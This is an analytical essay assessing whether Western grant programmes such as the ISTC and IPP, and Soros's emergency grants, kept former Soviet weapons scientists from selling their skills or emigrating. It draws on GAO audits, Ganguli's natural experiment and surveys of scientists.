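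Even so, the calculation is useful because it makes donors justify their choices in terms of the danger. The quality of the science matters only if it helps to keep people in civilian work, and a partner's contribution matters because it lowers the donor's cost. If a ministry will not allow grants at an institute, *e* is zero there, and so is the result, however dangerous the staff's skills are. Spending on ordinary grants in that field will not help. A donor might do better to pay for a small first project, mainly to gain access, and judge it by whether a second institute then applies.

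### How the ISTC scored its own projects

The ISTC began to review the results of completed projects by scientific area only after more than 17 years of work. ISTC (2012) reports on 16 Russian projects on nuclear safeguards, safety and security. A panel of six specialists gave four projects an A for meeting all their objectives, six an A/B for meeting most of them, and six a B for meeting them partially. The panel called these results "quite positive".

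The 16 projects were not a random sample. Experts from the US Department of Energy made the first selection, mainly from projects that had started after 2000 and cost more than $150,000. The panel's chairman and secretary then added several that the scientific committee had strongly recommended before the projects began. The review lists the design institute at Sarov as the lead on 13 of the 16. The good marks are therefore weak evidence about the centre's other 2,700 projects, most of which were in other fields.

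Four of the six reviewers also had ties to the work. Two were officials of the Department of Energy, whose experts had made the first selection. Another worked at the institute in Obninsk that had led a project on accounting for nuclear materials, and a fourth advised the European Commission's research centre, the project's foreign collaborator. That project received one of the highest ratings. The six reviewers largely agreed, so these ties may not have affected the ratings, but an outside panel would have been more convincing.

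The reviewers judged each project on six criteria:

- whether it completed its tasks, met its objectives and was worth the cost;
- what it contributed to its field;
- whether it led to further research, new products or patents;
- how widely the team published its results;
- whether it built links among institutes in the former Soviet republics;
- how well the team worked with foreign partners.

The reviewers did not score the risk from the scientists, including how rare their weapons skills were, whether anyone had tried to recruit them, or where they worked after the grant ended. In terms of the rule, they assessed research quality and part of the cost, but not *N*, *p*, *H* or *e*. A project could have earned an A without employing anyone with weapons experience, or a B for uninteresting results even if it had kept a key designer from going abroad.

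The panel also had rather thin evidence on the criteria it did use. It asked for presentations on 12 projects but heard only six, because the other project managers did not appear. Only four of the 16 projects led to international publications, and six led to patents, all filed in Russia. The panel blamed much of this on poor language skills, and it made allowance for the early projects, whose methods had been advanced in their day.

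Several of the projects may also have reduced the danger through what they produced, such as seals that show when someone has tampered with a container, a portable system for identifying uranium and plutonium, and stronger casks for transporting nuclear material. Russian facilities went on to make considerable use of the identification system. If it made theft harder, a donor could have bought the same security benefit from engineers who had never worked on weapons.

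The panel nevertheless concluded that ISTC projects had helped keep essential scientific knowledge within Russia. To test this claim about retention, the panel would have needed to know how many participants had stayed and how many would have stayed without the grants.

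## Did the grants keep scientists from selling their skills or emigrating?

A grant prevented a sale only if the scientist would otherwise have sold his skills. Nobody can observe what would have happened without a grant (the counterfactual), so evaluators look for similar people who received nothing. The economist Ina Ganguli came closest to finding such a group, but she studied civilian researchers. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed scientists with and without Western grants, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. The rest of the evidence comes from surveys in the closed cities, an official assessment in 1996 and the Department of Energy's count of new jobs, and none of it has a comparison group.

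### Why few known sales do not prove success

The simplest argument for the grants is that the feared exodus never came. The known cases, mostly failed attempts, involve about 70 specialists. But this number depends on how many transfers investigators discover as well as how many take place, and it doesn't show how many would have taken place without the grants. The invented figures below describe two scenarios in which investigators would know of exactly five transfers.

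| Invented figures | Grants changed nothing | Grants prevented most transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers without grants | 10 | 200 |
| Transfers with grants | 10 | 50 |
| Share that investigators discover | 50% | 10% |
| Known transfers | 5 | 5 |
| Transfers prevented | 0 | 150 |

Investigators miss some cases. In their introduction to Tikhonov's *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (2001), Alexander Pikayev and Jon Wolfsthal knew of one attempt by a large group, the missile engineers from Miass, and of no concrete evidence that anyone else had emigrated to sell weapons skills. But by then Danilenko, the explosives expert from Chelyabinsk-70, had been working in Iran since 1996, and outsiders did not name him for another decade. About 300 people from Biopreparat, which ran much of the Soviet biological weapons programme, had left the former Soviet Union. A Pentagon adviser quoted in Issues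 in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* said that no one knew how many had gone to countries of concern.

Pikayev and Wolfsthal pointed out that counts of emigrants also miss skills that scientists pass on by telephone, fax or computer. Parrish and Robinson (2000) thought the danger had moved from emigration towards training foreign specialists at institutions in the former Soviet republics. In July 1998, for example, the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at the Baltic State Technical University in St Petersburg on national security grounds.

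Some scientists were willing to sell their skills but could not find a buyer. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the biological institute at Obolensk, wrote in his memoirs that he was desperate for work in March 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. In May 1993 he made a similar offer to the president of Kalmykia, a republic within Russia, but reportedly received no response. The ISTC had not yet opened, so its grants cannot explain why neither offer led to work. If he had been on a grant at the time, an evaluator could easily have counted him as a success.

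Even a perfect experiment might not have shown whether grants prevented sales, because sales were so rare. Suppose donors had chosen 12,500 specialists at random for grants, about as many as the ISTC had paid by March 1996, and left another 12,500 without. If one in a thousand specialists sells their skills without a grant, and grants prevent 30 percent of sales, there would be about 9 sales in the first group and 12 or 13 in the second. Chance alone would often produce a difference that large. Researchers have therefore mostly measured things that happen more often, such as leaving science, moving abroad or being willing to work for a dangerous government.

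### A natural experiment with $500 grants

Ganguli (2011), in *Saving Soviet Science*, studied the $500 emergency grants that George Soros's International Science Foundation gave to basic scientists in 1993. The foundation did not choose the recipients by judging them. The paper puts $500 at about a year's salary at the time. At the mid-1990s figure of $100 a month, it would have been only five months' salary, probably because scientists' pay was worth even less in dollars in 1993.

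Soros wanted to pay people quickly, and the foundation handed out the grants only four months after announcing them. It had no time for peer review, so it set a simple threshold of at least three articles in qualifying journals between 1988 and 1993. Applicants also had to certify that they would spend most of 1993 on their research, had not worked abroad for more than three months in 1992 and had earned no more than $1,000 that year. Every applicant who met these conditions got the money.

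Scientists who win grants are usually better or better connected than those who do not, so they might have published more and stayed in science anyway. The threshold let Ganguli avoid much of this problem. Her example is two Moscow physicists of about the same age who each published two articles in 1992 and one some years earlier. One qualified because her earlier article came out in 1988, while the other did not because his came out in 1987. Nobody in 1987 could have known that the date would matter six years later, so scientists on either side of the line probably did not differ much in talent or ambition.

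Ganguli collected authors' names from leading Soviet and Russian journals, matched them to the foundation's lists of grantees and tracked their later articles. She compared 386 scientists just below the eligibility threshold, who had published the earliest of their three articles in 1987, with 543 just above it. The groups were similar in field, career length and earlier publications, although the eligible group had somewhat more Russians (71 percent against 64 percent).

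Many eligible scientists never applied, and a few of those below the threshold appear as grantees, partly because of errors in matching names. The records show grants for 26 percent of the eligible group and 11 percent of the other. To find the effect of receiving a grant, rather than of being eligible for one, she divided the difference in results by the difference in the share who received the money:

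effect of a grant = (result above − result below) ÷ (share with grants above − share with grants below)

In the eligible group, 55.4 percent of scientists were still publishing in 1998–2002, against 49.5 percent of those just below the threshold, a gap of 5.9 percentage points. The share with grants was 14.8 points higher in the eligible group. Dividing 5.9 by 14.8 gives 0.40, so a grant raised a scientist's chance of still publishing by about 40 percentage points, assuming that crossing the threshold affected scientists only through the grant. Ganguli's main estimate, from 2,602 scientists whose first qualifying article appeared between 1983 and 1991, is almost the same.

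The table gives her main estimates. Effects on staying in science and on emigrating are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks a result that would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time if the grant had no effect.

| Effect of the $500 grant | All | Outside Moscow | Moscow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles published, 1994–1997 | +1.9* | +2.0* | +1.7 |
| Still in science, 1994–1997 | +8 | +38* | −54 |
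| Still in science, 1998–2002 | +41* | +62 | −5 |
| Emigrated after 1993 | −12 | +4 | −32* |

Scientists just below the threshold published an average of 1.7 articles in 1994–1997, so the grant more than doubled the output of those near the threshold. The effect on staying in science was strongest outside Moscow. Ganguli had expected this, because Moscow offered better-paid jobs outside research and more sources of research money, and $500 bought less there. Oddly, the single payment mattered more after five years than at first. She suggests that it may have helped people get through the worst period and stay in touch with their colleagues until conditions improved.

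She also tested false thresholds where no grant was at stake, such as having four articles instead of three, and found no jump in output. When she followed the 929 scientists closest to the eligibility threshold over time, she found that eligibility raised their yearly output by about 20 percent, though this result was less certain. This is a low estimate of a grant's effect because it averages over everyone who qualified, and about three-quarters of them had no grant.

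The results for emigration are much weaker. The fall for all scientists could have been chance. The grants may have reduced emigration from Moscow, but the estimated fall of 32 percentage points is suspiciously large. Only about 10 percent of the scientists just below the threshold emigrated, counting only those who kept publishing. For a grant to cut emigration by 32 points, its recipients would otherwise have had to leave at more than three times that rate. In Moscow, too, eligibility raised the chance of receiving a grant by only about 10 points, so the calculation multiplies any accidental difference between scientists above and below the threshold roughly tenfold.

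A second grant seems to have increased emigration. The foundation gave a further $1,000 each to about 2,000 scientists who had published in the most influential journals, to divide among their research teams. Ganguli matched each of these team leaders with a similar scientist who had scored slightly lower. The grant recipients published about 8 percent more and were 5.7 percentage points more likely to emigrate. She thinks the extra help probably kept them productive, which preserved their chance of getting a job abroad. Their younger co-authors were 12 percentage points more likely to stay in science up to 1997, but the difference had disappeared by 1998–2002.

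The emigration figures come from the 2011 draft. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017), the published article, reports in its abstract that the grants more than doubled publications and kept scientists in science, but the abstract does not mention emigration.

### Would the result hold for weapons specialists?

The study is good evidence that a small grant can change a scientist's career when his salary has collapsed, but much weaker evidence that similar grants stopped weapons specialists from selling their skills.

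The first difficulty is that Ganguli's measures would probably not distinguish scientists who sold their weapons skills abroad from those who took harmless jobs. She counted a scientist as still in science if he published at least one article in the period, and as an emigrant if an article gave a foreign address. A microbiologist who joined a secret programme abroad would probably have published nothing, so she would have counted him as having left science, along with a physicist who opened a shop. Science loses both men, but a donor worried about weapons is concerned only about the microbiologist.

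The scientists also differed from weapons engineers, as they were mainly basic researchers at academy institutes who published openly. The results apply only to those with about three articles in the period. A warhead engineer might have had few open publications, and the secrets he held made it harder for him to travel. But he may have been easier to help in one respect, because the closed cities had few other employers, like the places outside Moscow where the grants did most to keep people in science.

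Soros's grant was also a single payment of $500, and nobody checked how the scientists spent the money or their time. The ISTC paid for recorded days of work, often over several years, and connected its teams with foreign collaborators. The extra money and contact might strengthen the effect on staying in civilian research. But evidence from the team grants suggests that supporting a whole group can also help its leader find a job abroad. A move to an American university would defeat the aim of retention but would not add to the spread of weapons.

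### What scientists said they would do

*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reports a survey of 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes, conducted in 2002 and 2003. Ball was a national security analyst at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and Gerber was a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin. They asked more directly about the danger, including whether the scientists would consider moving to North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq to work in their fields.

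About a fifth of the scientists surveyed said they would consider moving to one of the four countries. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Kennan Institute's summary of a lecture Ball gave in December 2004, breaks down the sample by grant history. Half had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied without success and 38 percent had never applied. Among those with Western grants, 12 percent would consider moving, compared with 25 percent of the others. Ball concluded that "the programs work".

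With about 300 people in each group, a gap of 13 points is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the published percentages are not quite consistent. Rates of 12 and 25 percent in two equal groups average 18.5 percent, but Ball gave an overall figure of 21 percent. Some of the numbers may come from different sets of answers.

The larger problem is that the half of the scientists who had grants were not chosen at random. A physicist who speaks English and has friends in California is more likely to win an American grant, and probably less likely to want a job in North Korea even without the grant. Ball and Gerber reported some evidence against this explanation in a 2005 conference paper, also called *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*. They found that Russian grants did not reduce scientists' willingness to work in these countries. If Western grants had appeared to reduce it only because they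 went to successful scientists, we would expect Russian grants to show the same effect. But Western donors may still have chosen people who already favoured the West.

The 12 percent who had applied without success, about 70 people, would make a better comparison group. They had also wanted a Western grant, so they were probably more like the winners than those who had never applied were. Ball combined the unsuccessful applicants and those who had never applied in her figure of 25 percent. If the two groups were equally willing to move, that would strengthen the case for the grants, although donors may have turned down the weaker scientists, in which case the unsuccessful applicants could still differ from the winners.

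Some scientists may also not have answered candidly. The State Department paid for the survey with ISTC money to evaluate its own programmes, so scientists who hoped for another grant had a reason to give the answer donors wanted. Those without grants had less to lose by admitting that they would consider working in Iran. This would widen the gap between the two groups' answers even if they felt the same.

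The sample left out some of the most important people because Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy refused to let the researchers into its institutes, including the warhead design centres. Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing to move. Respondents who had done weapons-related research were neither more nor less willing than other respondents, so the results might extend to weapons specialists, but the survey could not test this at the ministry's institutes.

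Finally, scientists who are willing to consider a job may never take one. If a fifth of Schweitzer's 60,000 specialists had been willing, that would have been 12,000 people, or about 170 for every known case. Most would have needed an offer, a way past the security services and the nerve to go. A grant that makes someone less willing probably reduces the danger, but nobody knows how many sales a 13-point difference on this question corresponds to.

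### Surveys in the closed cities

Valentin Tikhonov, a Russian sociologist who specialised in migration, surveyed the people whom Ball and Gerber could not reach. His survey for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, covered staff in five nuclear cities, including Sarov and Snezhinsk, and at missile enterprises in Miass, Votkinsk and Korolev. More than 62 percent of employees in the nuclear cities earned less than $50 a month. A senior scientist on a Science Center grant could earn $50 in two and a half days.

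| Answers in Tikhonov's surveys | Nuclear cities | Missile enterprises |
|---|---|---|
| Had to take a second job | 58% | 28% |
| Said conditions had worsened since 1992 | 89% | 67% |
| Would like to work abroad (nuclear) or emigrate (missile) | 14% | 25% |

Tikhonov also found that 21 percent of the missile specialists would work in another country's military complex and 6 percent of the nuclear experts were interested in moving "any place at all". One respondent said "the main thing is that I should be paid money". Carnegie took the results as a sign that a significant share of Russia's experts might sell their services.

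The two columns make it harder to explain the wish to leave by poverty alone. The nuclear staff were more likely to report hardship, yet fewer of them wanted to leave, even though working abroad for a time is a smaller step than emigrating. This is possibly because they lived in fenced cities and knew secrets that would have made leaving seem unrealistic. Missile enterprises were in or near open cities, and specialists in Miass knew that some of their colleagues had already tried to leave. If so, restrictions and contacts may have influenced people's plans as much as pay did.

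Tikhonov's surveys are good evidence about conditions in the weapons complex after several years of Western help, including how many people were still in difficulty despite the grants. But the main results do not separate people with grants from people without, so they cannot show whether a grant changed anyone's plans. The low share of nuclear staff who wanted to leave might be due to Western projects at Sarov and Snezhinsk, the fences around the closed cities, or both.

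### The 1996 assessment and the missing jobs

The most favourable official assessment came after the ISTC's first two years, when the National Research Council judged the centre "successful and effective in meeting its primary objective" and thought this had helped to reduce the risk that weapons would spread. The council's committee had reviewed the centre's aims and plans, talked to American and former Soviet officials, and met grant recipients and institute directors.

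This was reasonable evidence for part of the conclusion, because scientists and directors could describe what they were working on and the committee's specialists could judge whether it was serious civilian research. The committee also thought meaningful work relieved the demoralisation that might otherwise lead scientists to accept offers from unfriendly governments. That may well be true, but the committee did not compare scientists who had grants with scientists who did not. Most of the people it spoke to also had a stake in the centre's future.

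The committee also found that the risk of proliferation "remains high". The United States planned to phase out its funding by 2003, and the committee recommended that it continue until then and probably beyond. A programme can work and still be needed, but if few known sales count as success and continuing danger counts as a reason to spend more, it is hard to say what result would have led the committee to recommend stopping.

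As a more concrete measure, the Department of Energy claimed that its IPP programme had created 2,790 long-term jobs in private companies by April 2007. A permanent civilian job would be better evidence of redirection than a grant, because the scientist's pay would no longer depend on a donor.

GAO reviewed 48 of the 50 projects that the department considered commercial successes and could not confirm many of the jobs the department had reported. For example, the department had reported 350 jobs at one Russian institute, but officials there said that only 160 people had worked in them, most of them part-time. The officials could not account for jobs at other institutes that had once taken part.

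The numbers came from a yearly survey of the American companies in the programme's industry coalition. The department trusted the companies and institutes to answer honestly and did not check their answers. A company that had received help from the programme had some reason to report a high figure, which the department had little reason to question. GAO found that the department could not show that the other jobs existed, though they may have existed.

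If all 2,790 jobs were real, the programme's total spending since 1994 came to about $111,000 per job. The count would still not show how many of these people would have found civilian work anyway, which was becoming easier in Russia by 2007, or whether they were weapons scientists, as many IPP participants were not.

### Other reasons why scientists did not sell

No exodus of scientists took place in the two years before the ISTC opened, even though their pay had collapsed and Western help was only beginning. Something other than the ISTC's grants must have kept most specialists from leaving, and may have continued to do so after the grants began.

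Russia's economic recovery is a good explanation for the later years. Pronskikh (2026), in *Selling the Stock, Not the Cream*, a study of Soviet scientists who moved to the United States, notes that departures shrank to a small fraction of the research workforce as the economy recovered in the 2000s. But the recovery came too late to explain the 1990s. Ball reports that state funding for science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994, and Tikhonov still found great hardship at the end of the decade.

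State controls on travel were in place from the start. In the largest known attempt to leave, police rather than grants stopped the missile engineers from Miass as they were setting off for North Korea. Staff in the closed cities needed permission to travel, and most of the scientists in Ball and Gerber's survey approved of restricting weapons researchers' right to work abroad. Controls work less well against consulting by telephone, and they do not stop sales that the government has approved. They may also have made the grants more effective, because a specialist who cannot easily leave has more reason to accept modest pay at home.

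Loyalty probably mattered too. Ball found that Russian scientists felt a strong moral responsibility for how others used their research and put the national interest above their own. Schweitzer formed a similar impression from his visits. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* (2009), a later analysis of the same 602 scientists, found that such norms were common but "far from universal", and that younger scientists, who had the longest careers ahead of them, were more likely to hold individualistic views. Loyalty could therefore explain why most people refused to sell, but it would explain the gap between people with and without Western grants only if the grants had gone to more loyal scientists or had made their recipients more loyal.

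Many scientists also found other ways to earn a living. Dezhina and Graham (2002) describe leading scientists who took top positions in the United States and Europe, and thousands of others who left science. A former weapons engineer who repaired cars in Moscow could feed his family without working for a foreign military. This reduced the danger but did not eliminate it, because he kept his skills for at least a few years.

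Emigration to the West may have done more than the grants to reduce the pressure on scientists to sell their skills, at least among physicists. Pronskikh cites estimates, based on publication records, that about 15,000 researchers emigrated from the former Soviet Union between the 1990s and the 2010s. Perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 of them worked in particle and nuclear physics, or 5 to 7 percent of the world's researchers in those fields. Even 2,000 is nearly 30 times the number of specialists involved in known cases of attempted or suspected sales.

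Scientists who left in the early 1990s often did well. Alexei Abrikosov, who later shared a Nobel Prize, joined Argonne National Laboratory in 1991 and led its theory group for condensed matter, the physics of solids and liquids. Pronskikh argues that many less distinguished scientists also found academic posts, because American institutions wanted methods that Soviet researchers had developed in isolation. A 1992 immigration act made them easier to hire.

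After about 2000 the same kind of scientist had poorer prospects. By then Western researchers had absorbed much of the Soviet expertise, and more Chinese and Indian scientists with American doctorates were competing for posts. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made American institutions warier of foreigners, and the immigration act expired for good in 2006. Many of the later arrivals took subordinate jobs in groups led by other former Soviet scientists.

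If Pronskikh is right, the West was easiest to enter when Russian scientists were poorest, and became harder to enter as Russia recovered. Emigration would then be the explanation for the 1990s, and Russia's recovery the explanation for the years after. Together they could explain much of why so few scientists are known to have sold their skills, even if the grants had no effect.

Pronskikh's evidence is too broad to confirm this. The paper combines totals from publication records and official statistics with the careers of individual scientists, many of them famous, and Pronskikh's own observations at one laboratory. Pronskikh acknowledges that no comprehensive register links émigré scientists to their later careers. The cases illustrate how someone could use Soviet expertise to get an American post, but they do not show how often this happened. The paper is also about academic careers rather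 than weapons.

In *Who Leaves and Who Stays?*, Ganguli used records of over 15,000 Russian scientists who had published in top Soviet journals, and found that emigrants were younger than those who stayed, more often men, and among the more productive. The productivity finding is compatible with Pronskikh's claim that the market, rather than talent, explains why early emigrants did better than later ones. In Ball and Gerber's survey, men and younger scientists were also more willing than others to consider working in the four countries listed. Emigration to the West may therefore have removed many of the scientists most likely to accept an offer from Iran or North Korea.

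It is less clear that people with weapons secrets could emigrate to the West in the same way. A theoretical physicist from Moscow could apply to Princeton with a list of articles, while a detonator specialist from Snezhinsk had little he could legally show an American university and might not get permission to leave. Emigration to the West therefore explains more about the open scientists in Ganguli's and Pronskikh's studies than about weapons specialists. For specialists in the closed cities, state controls and loyalty are the likelier alternative explanations to the grants, and no study has separated the effect of the grants from either.

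## Do the grants sustain weapons institutes, and when should they end?

Scientists who stayed in their home country because of a grant usually stayed at a weapons institute. Officials at 10 of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes that GAO interviewed in 2007 said money from the Department of Energy's IPP programme had helped them recruit, hire and retain younger scientists. The department had set up the programme because it feared what Soviet-trained weapons scientists might do, but some institutes were using it to hire those scientists' successors. GAO thought this could prolong the danger, and accused the department of having a "mistaken and naive impression" of why the institutes wanted young people on the projects.

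### How civilian money can help weapons work

Critics claim that the grants free money for weapons, because the government saves the wages it would have paid scientists for the days they spend on grant projects. Critics also claim that the grants hold together teams that would otherwise have broken up, and that the government can later put them back to work on weapons. The same dollar cannot do both, because it frees money only if the government would have paid the scientists without the grant, in which case the grant did not keep the team together.

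In the 1990s the grants were more likely to be keeping teams together. According to GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000), the budget of the institute at Obolensk fell from about $25 million in 1991 to $2.5 million in 1999. Directors of the biological institutes said that the grants were crucial to their budgets and helped them keep their core scientists. The former deputy chief of Biopreparat, who had moved to the United States, believed that its leaders tolerated foreign money because they could no longer fund the institutes themselves and the grants kept the staff together and working. Biopreparat still had some power over the institutes, and had recently fired the director of one that received a lot of American money.

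The United States allocated about $20 million to biological projects from 1994 to 1999. If none of that money had stayed in America, each institute it reached would have received roughly $100,000 a year. That was a small sum by American standards, but senior scientists at the institutes earned $40 to $80 a month. At $60 a month, $100,000 would have covered nearly 140 salaries for a year.

By 2007 the Russian government could afford to pay its scientists, and officials at 14 of the 22 institutes told GAO that salaries arrived regularly. A grant was then more likely to free government money for other uses, but the amounts were too small to matter much to Russia as a whole. The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program* (2011) put Russia's plan to modernise its forces by 2020 at $700 billion. All the ISTC's donors had provided about $1 billion in 17 years, less than 0.2 percent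 of that amount, though a single ministry or institute could still have gained. In 2000 GAO had warned that American support for open institutes might let Russia move its own funds to closed ones, but it gave no evidence that Russia had done so.

The concern that the grants helped weapons institutes recruit young scientists is harder to dismiss, because the grants offered foreign contacts as well as pay. Many of the officials who spoke to GAO worried that staff would leave for the United States or Western Europe, but saw little danger of them going to countries of concern. If they were right, some young physicists stayed at weapons institutes because of IPP money when they might have taken harmless jobs in Germany or California.

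Congress's 1999 ban on IPP wages for people still working on chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles did little to answer either claim. An institute could assign other people to that work, and the ban did not cover nuclear weapons. More than one of the institutes GAO visited in 2007 said it still did some weapons-related work. The private jobs IPP claimed to have created did not always take people away from the institutes, because 898 of the 2,790 were part-time and the department did not require anyone to resign.

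Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official for nonproliferation, told The Moscow Times that the ISTC's support for weapons institutes had probably undone whatever good the ISTC did. Kevin Ryan, a retired American general at Harvard, replied that Russia's institutes were a small threat compared with the weapons programmes of Iran and North Korea, and that the United States and Russia were not on the verge of war. Ryan's argument was reasonable in April 2011 but has become weaker since Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Neither man offered evidence that the grants had contributed to a particular Russian weapon.

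### Dual-use research in biology

A microbiologist who works on a vaccine may still be practising much of what he did for a weapons programme, whereas a nuclear designer who makes artificial legs is not practising warhead design. Vaccine makers and weapons makers can use the same equipment, and research on how to treat an infection can also help someone cause one. Civilian research whose results could also serve weapons is called dual-use research.

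The problem grew when the United States expanded its programme for former Soviet biological weapons specialists. It planned to spend about $220 million from 2000 to 2004, roughly half of it on civilian research. At least $36 million was for research on dangerous microbes that might improve American defences. Several Pentagon officials thought the specialists were at least 20 years ahead of the Americans in understanding biological weapons. That would make them useful partners, but it would also mean they had the most knowledge to pass on to others.

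Smallpox is the clearest example. Vector, in Siberia, is one of two laboratories that the World Health Organization allows to keep the virus. In 2000 officials were reviewing at least four smallpox projects there, with a combined cost of about $5 million. They aimed to diagnose the disease quickly, study how it develops in animals, and find a drug against it. All three aims are valuable to doctors, but anyone who does the work also becomes better at growing and handling the virus.

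GAO described three ways in which such research could go wrong:

- an institute could divert the money to secret weapons work;
- scientists could do forbidden experiments under cover of an approved project;
- they could do only the approved work, and later use what they had learned to make weapons.

Donors had some protection against diversion of grant money because they paid scientists directly and audited the accounts. They relied on foreign collaborators to prevent forbidden experiments, and these collaborators typically met the project managers in person at least once a year. The Pentagon wanted an American scientist to live at the institute and work beside the Russians on the most sensitive projects. This would cost about $250,000 a year for each American, about what 350 Russian scientists earned at $60 a month, and could eventually take up half of the Pentagon's budget for joint research.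 Russia had not yet agreed to the arrangement, and the Pentagon said it would not fund those projects until Russia did.

American officials admitted that no safeguard could prevent the third danger, that a scientist would take his skills to one of the military institutes that Russia kept closed. The Department of Energy responded by refusing any new project that reviewers rated as high-risk. This was probably the safest rule, but it also excluded research that would have shown the Americans most about what the scientists could do. GAO did not test how well any of the safeguards worked.

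### What the donors got in return

The Departments of Defense, Energy and State argued in a joint reply to GAO that the benefits "far outweigh the remaining risks". The Acronym Institute (2000), a disarmament research group, reported this reply and a warning from Floyd Spence, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, that Congress should watch for unintended consequences.

The main benefit of the grants was access to the institutes. In 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to inspect one another's biological sites, but Russia stopped the inspections in 1994, and the treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors of its own. After that, joint research was one of the few ways into the laboratories. By 2000 it had given the Americans some access to more than 30 of about 50 non-military institutes, including 15 of the 20 in Russia that the State Department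 considered most important. In January 2000 the Pentagon told Congress it had "high confidence" that institutes such as Vector and Obolensk were not then working on offensive weapons.

That added knowledge that would have been hard to get from an embassy or a satellite. But the Pentagon still had no access to the military institutes, which were its greatest concern.

Before an institute received American money, its officials had to promise not to do offensive research and not to help countries of concern or terrorists. At three of the six institutes GAO visited in December 1999, officials said this promise had led them to refuse questionable research proposed by representatives of such countries. Their account links specific refusals to the grants, which the surveys of scientists' attitudes could not do. But the officials depended on American money and were talking to American auditors. State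 and Defense officials said they had evidence of similar effects at 15 or more institutes, but it was classified.

Personal contacts may also last longer than the grants. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002) suggested that relationships between people and between institutes might do a great deal to prevent the spread of weapons skills. A Russian director who knows an American colleague well can call that colleague when a stranger offers money, though nobody has measured how often this happens.

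### Would it be safer to let the teams break up?

The three departments argued that leaving the institutes alone would be more dangerous than funding them. After a team breaks up, its members keep their individual skills for several years, and a recruiter can approach them one at a time without a director or a foreign visitor noticing. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work on tacit knowledge supports the opposite conclusion, because a team's shared knowledge tends to disappear when its members separate.

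Whether a donor should let the teams break up depends on which danger it wants to reduce. Breaking them up makes it harder for Russia to restart its own biological programme, because the government would have to rebuild them. But it may, for some years, increase the risk that Iran will hire a single specialist who can solve a particular problem. American officials worried about both dangers, and a grant that reduced the second could increase the first.

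Officials at the six institutes GAO visited said they had lost up to half of their staff, and had let administrative and technical workers go to keep senior scientists. If Schweitzer was right that foreign buyers mostly needed people with practical experience, the institutes may have let go some of the people those buyers wanted. The officials said most of the scientists who left had gone to the United States or Europe, but did not say what happened to the technical workers.

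Donors could also pay to destroy the facilities. The United States spent about $4 million removing the equipment from the plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, the world's largest for producing anthrax as a weapon. A team can do less with its skills if it has no plant, so the subsidy objection applies less to grants combined with demolition than to grants alone. But the host country must consent. Kazakhstan signed an agreement that allowed the work, while Russia had not agreed by 2000, although the Pentagon had set aside $39 million to do the same there.

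### Whose interests did the programmes serve?

In *Our Own Worst Enemy?* (2011), Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University in Washington, blames the American side for much of what went wrong. She argues that the Departments of Defense, State and Energy each put their own organisational interests ahead of national security, and that this helps explain why the programmes failed to convert any significant part of the Soviet weapons complex to civilian use.

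Fedchenko (2012), reviewing Weiner's book *Our Own Worst Enemy?*, explains that departments distorted the programmes by fitting them to the way they already worked. A department with large laboratories, for example, tends to design a programme that its laboratories can run. Weiner also traces some problems to an early quarrel in Washington over whether the aid was defence or charity. One result was that an unusually small share of the money reached the people it was meant for.

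GAO's findings on the Department of Energy fit this account well. In 1999 it found that the department's own laboratories had kept 51 percent of IPP's money, 12 percent had supported American companies' participation, and 37 percent had gone to the institutes. In 2006, when the original danger had receded, a senior official told GAO that the department would keep IPP relevant by using its projects to support the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, the department's scheme to expand civilian nuclear power. The department then stopped requiring an American company to take part in those projects, although it had once treated commercial jobs as IPP's main purpose.

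Besides self-interest, the laboratories' expertise may explain their 51 percent share of the money. They employed the specialists who could judge a weapons scientist's proposal, and programme officials called their work essential. The division of the money does not show how much of that share paid for necessary work and how much suited the laboratories. But the department's search for a new purpose is hard to explain by the danger from Russian scientists, because its own officials thought that danger had declined.

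According to Fedchenko, Weiner finds that the programmes redirected far fewer people than their founders intended, but that the United States and Russia both gained from the openness, contact and good will they created. Her findings support the departments' argument about access but weaken their claims about new careers.

### Graduation

A programme that pays scientists because they are poor should stop paying them once they no longer are. The State Department planned to end ordinary support for an institute once it judged that the institute could manage without it, a step it called graduation. Its criteria included whether the institute paid salaries regularly and could attract money from elsewhere. From October 2005, to help institutes reach that point, the department paid for training and equipment that would help them sell their technology. By July 2007 the ISTC had supported 17 such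 efforts in Russia, of which two were complete.

The Department of Energy had no criteria for graduation, and GAO found that it was funding 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department had already graduated. One was the Kurchatov Institute, a large nuclear research centre in Moscow. The State Department considered it graduated from fiscal year 2003, and the ISTC's deputy director thought it was well off, but the Department of Energy had since funded six new projects there and at a related company. In 2000 IPP officials told GAO that they planned to stop funding new projects by fiscal year 2005, but in September 2007 officials said the programme did not need an exit strategy.

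The department argued that Russia had recovered unevenly and that many institutes were still vulnerable. GAO's auditors had seen some that were not, including a Ukrainian institute with a marble foyer and a collection of fine art after a $500,000 renovation. Donations had paid for the improvements, but GAO thought this was irrelevant.

A better argument for staying in touch with a graduated institute was that recruiters might still target its specialists, which by 2007 the department thought was the remaining danger. Regular salaries and outside income show that an institute is solvent, which addresses the fear of 1992 that poverty would drive scientists abroad, but they do not show whether a recruiter is talking to one of its specialists. The risk of targeted recruitment would justify a small programme of visits and joint research at the few institutes with the most sensitive skills, but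 it only weakly justifies 35 projects at a time when the department had not finished assessing which institutes were dangerous.

American officials had earlier considered a stricter standard for biological institutes. An institute would graduate when it could support itself and the United States no longer saw it as a threat. One idea was to turn a leading institute into an international centre open to scientists from around the world. This standard covers the security risk as well as the institute's finances, but an institute cannot meet it alone, because its government can shut out foreign scientists again.

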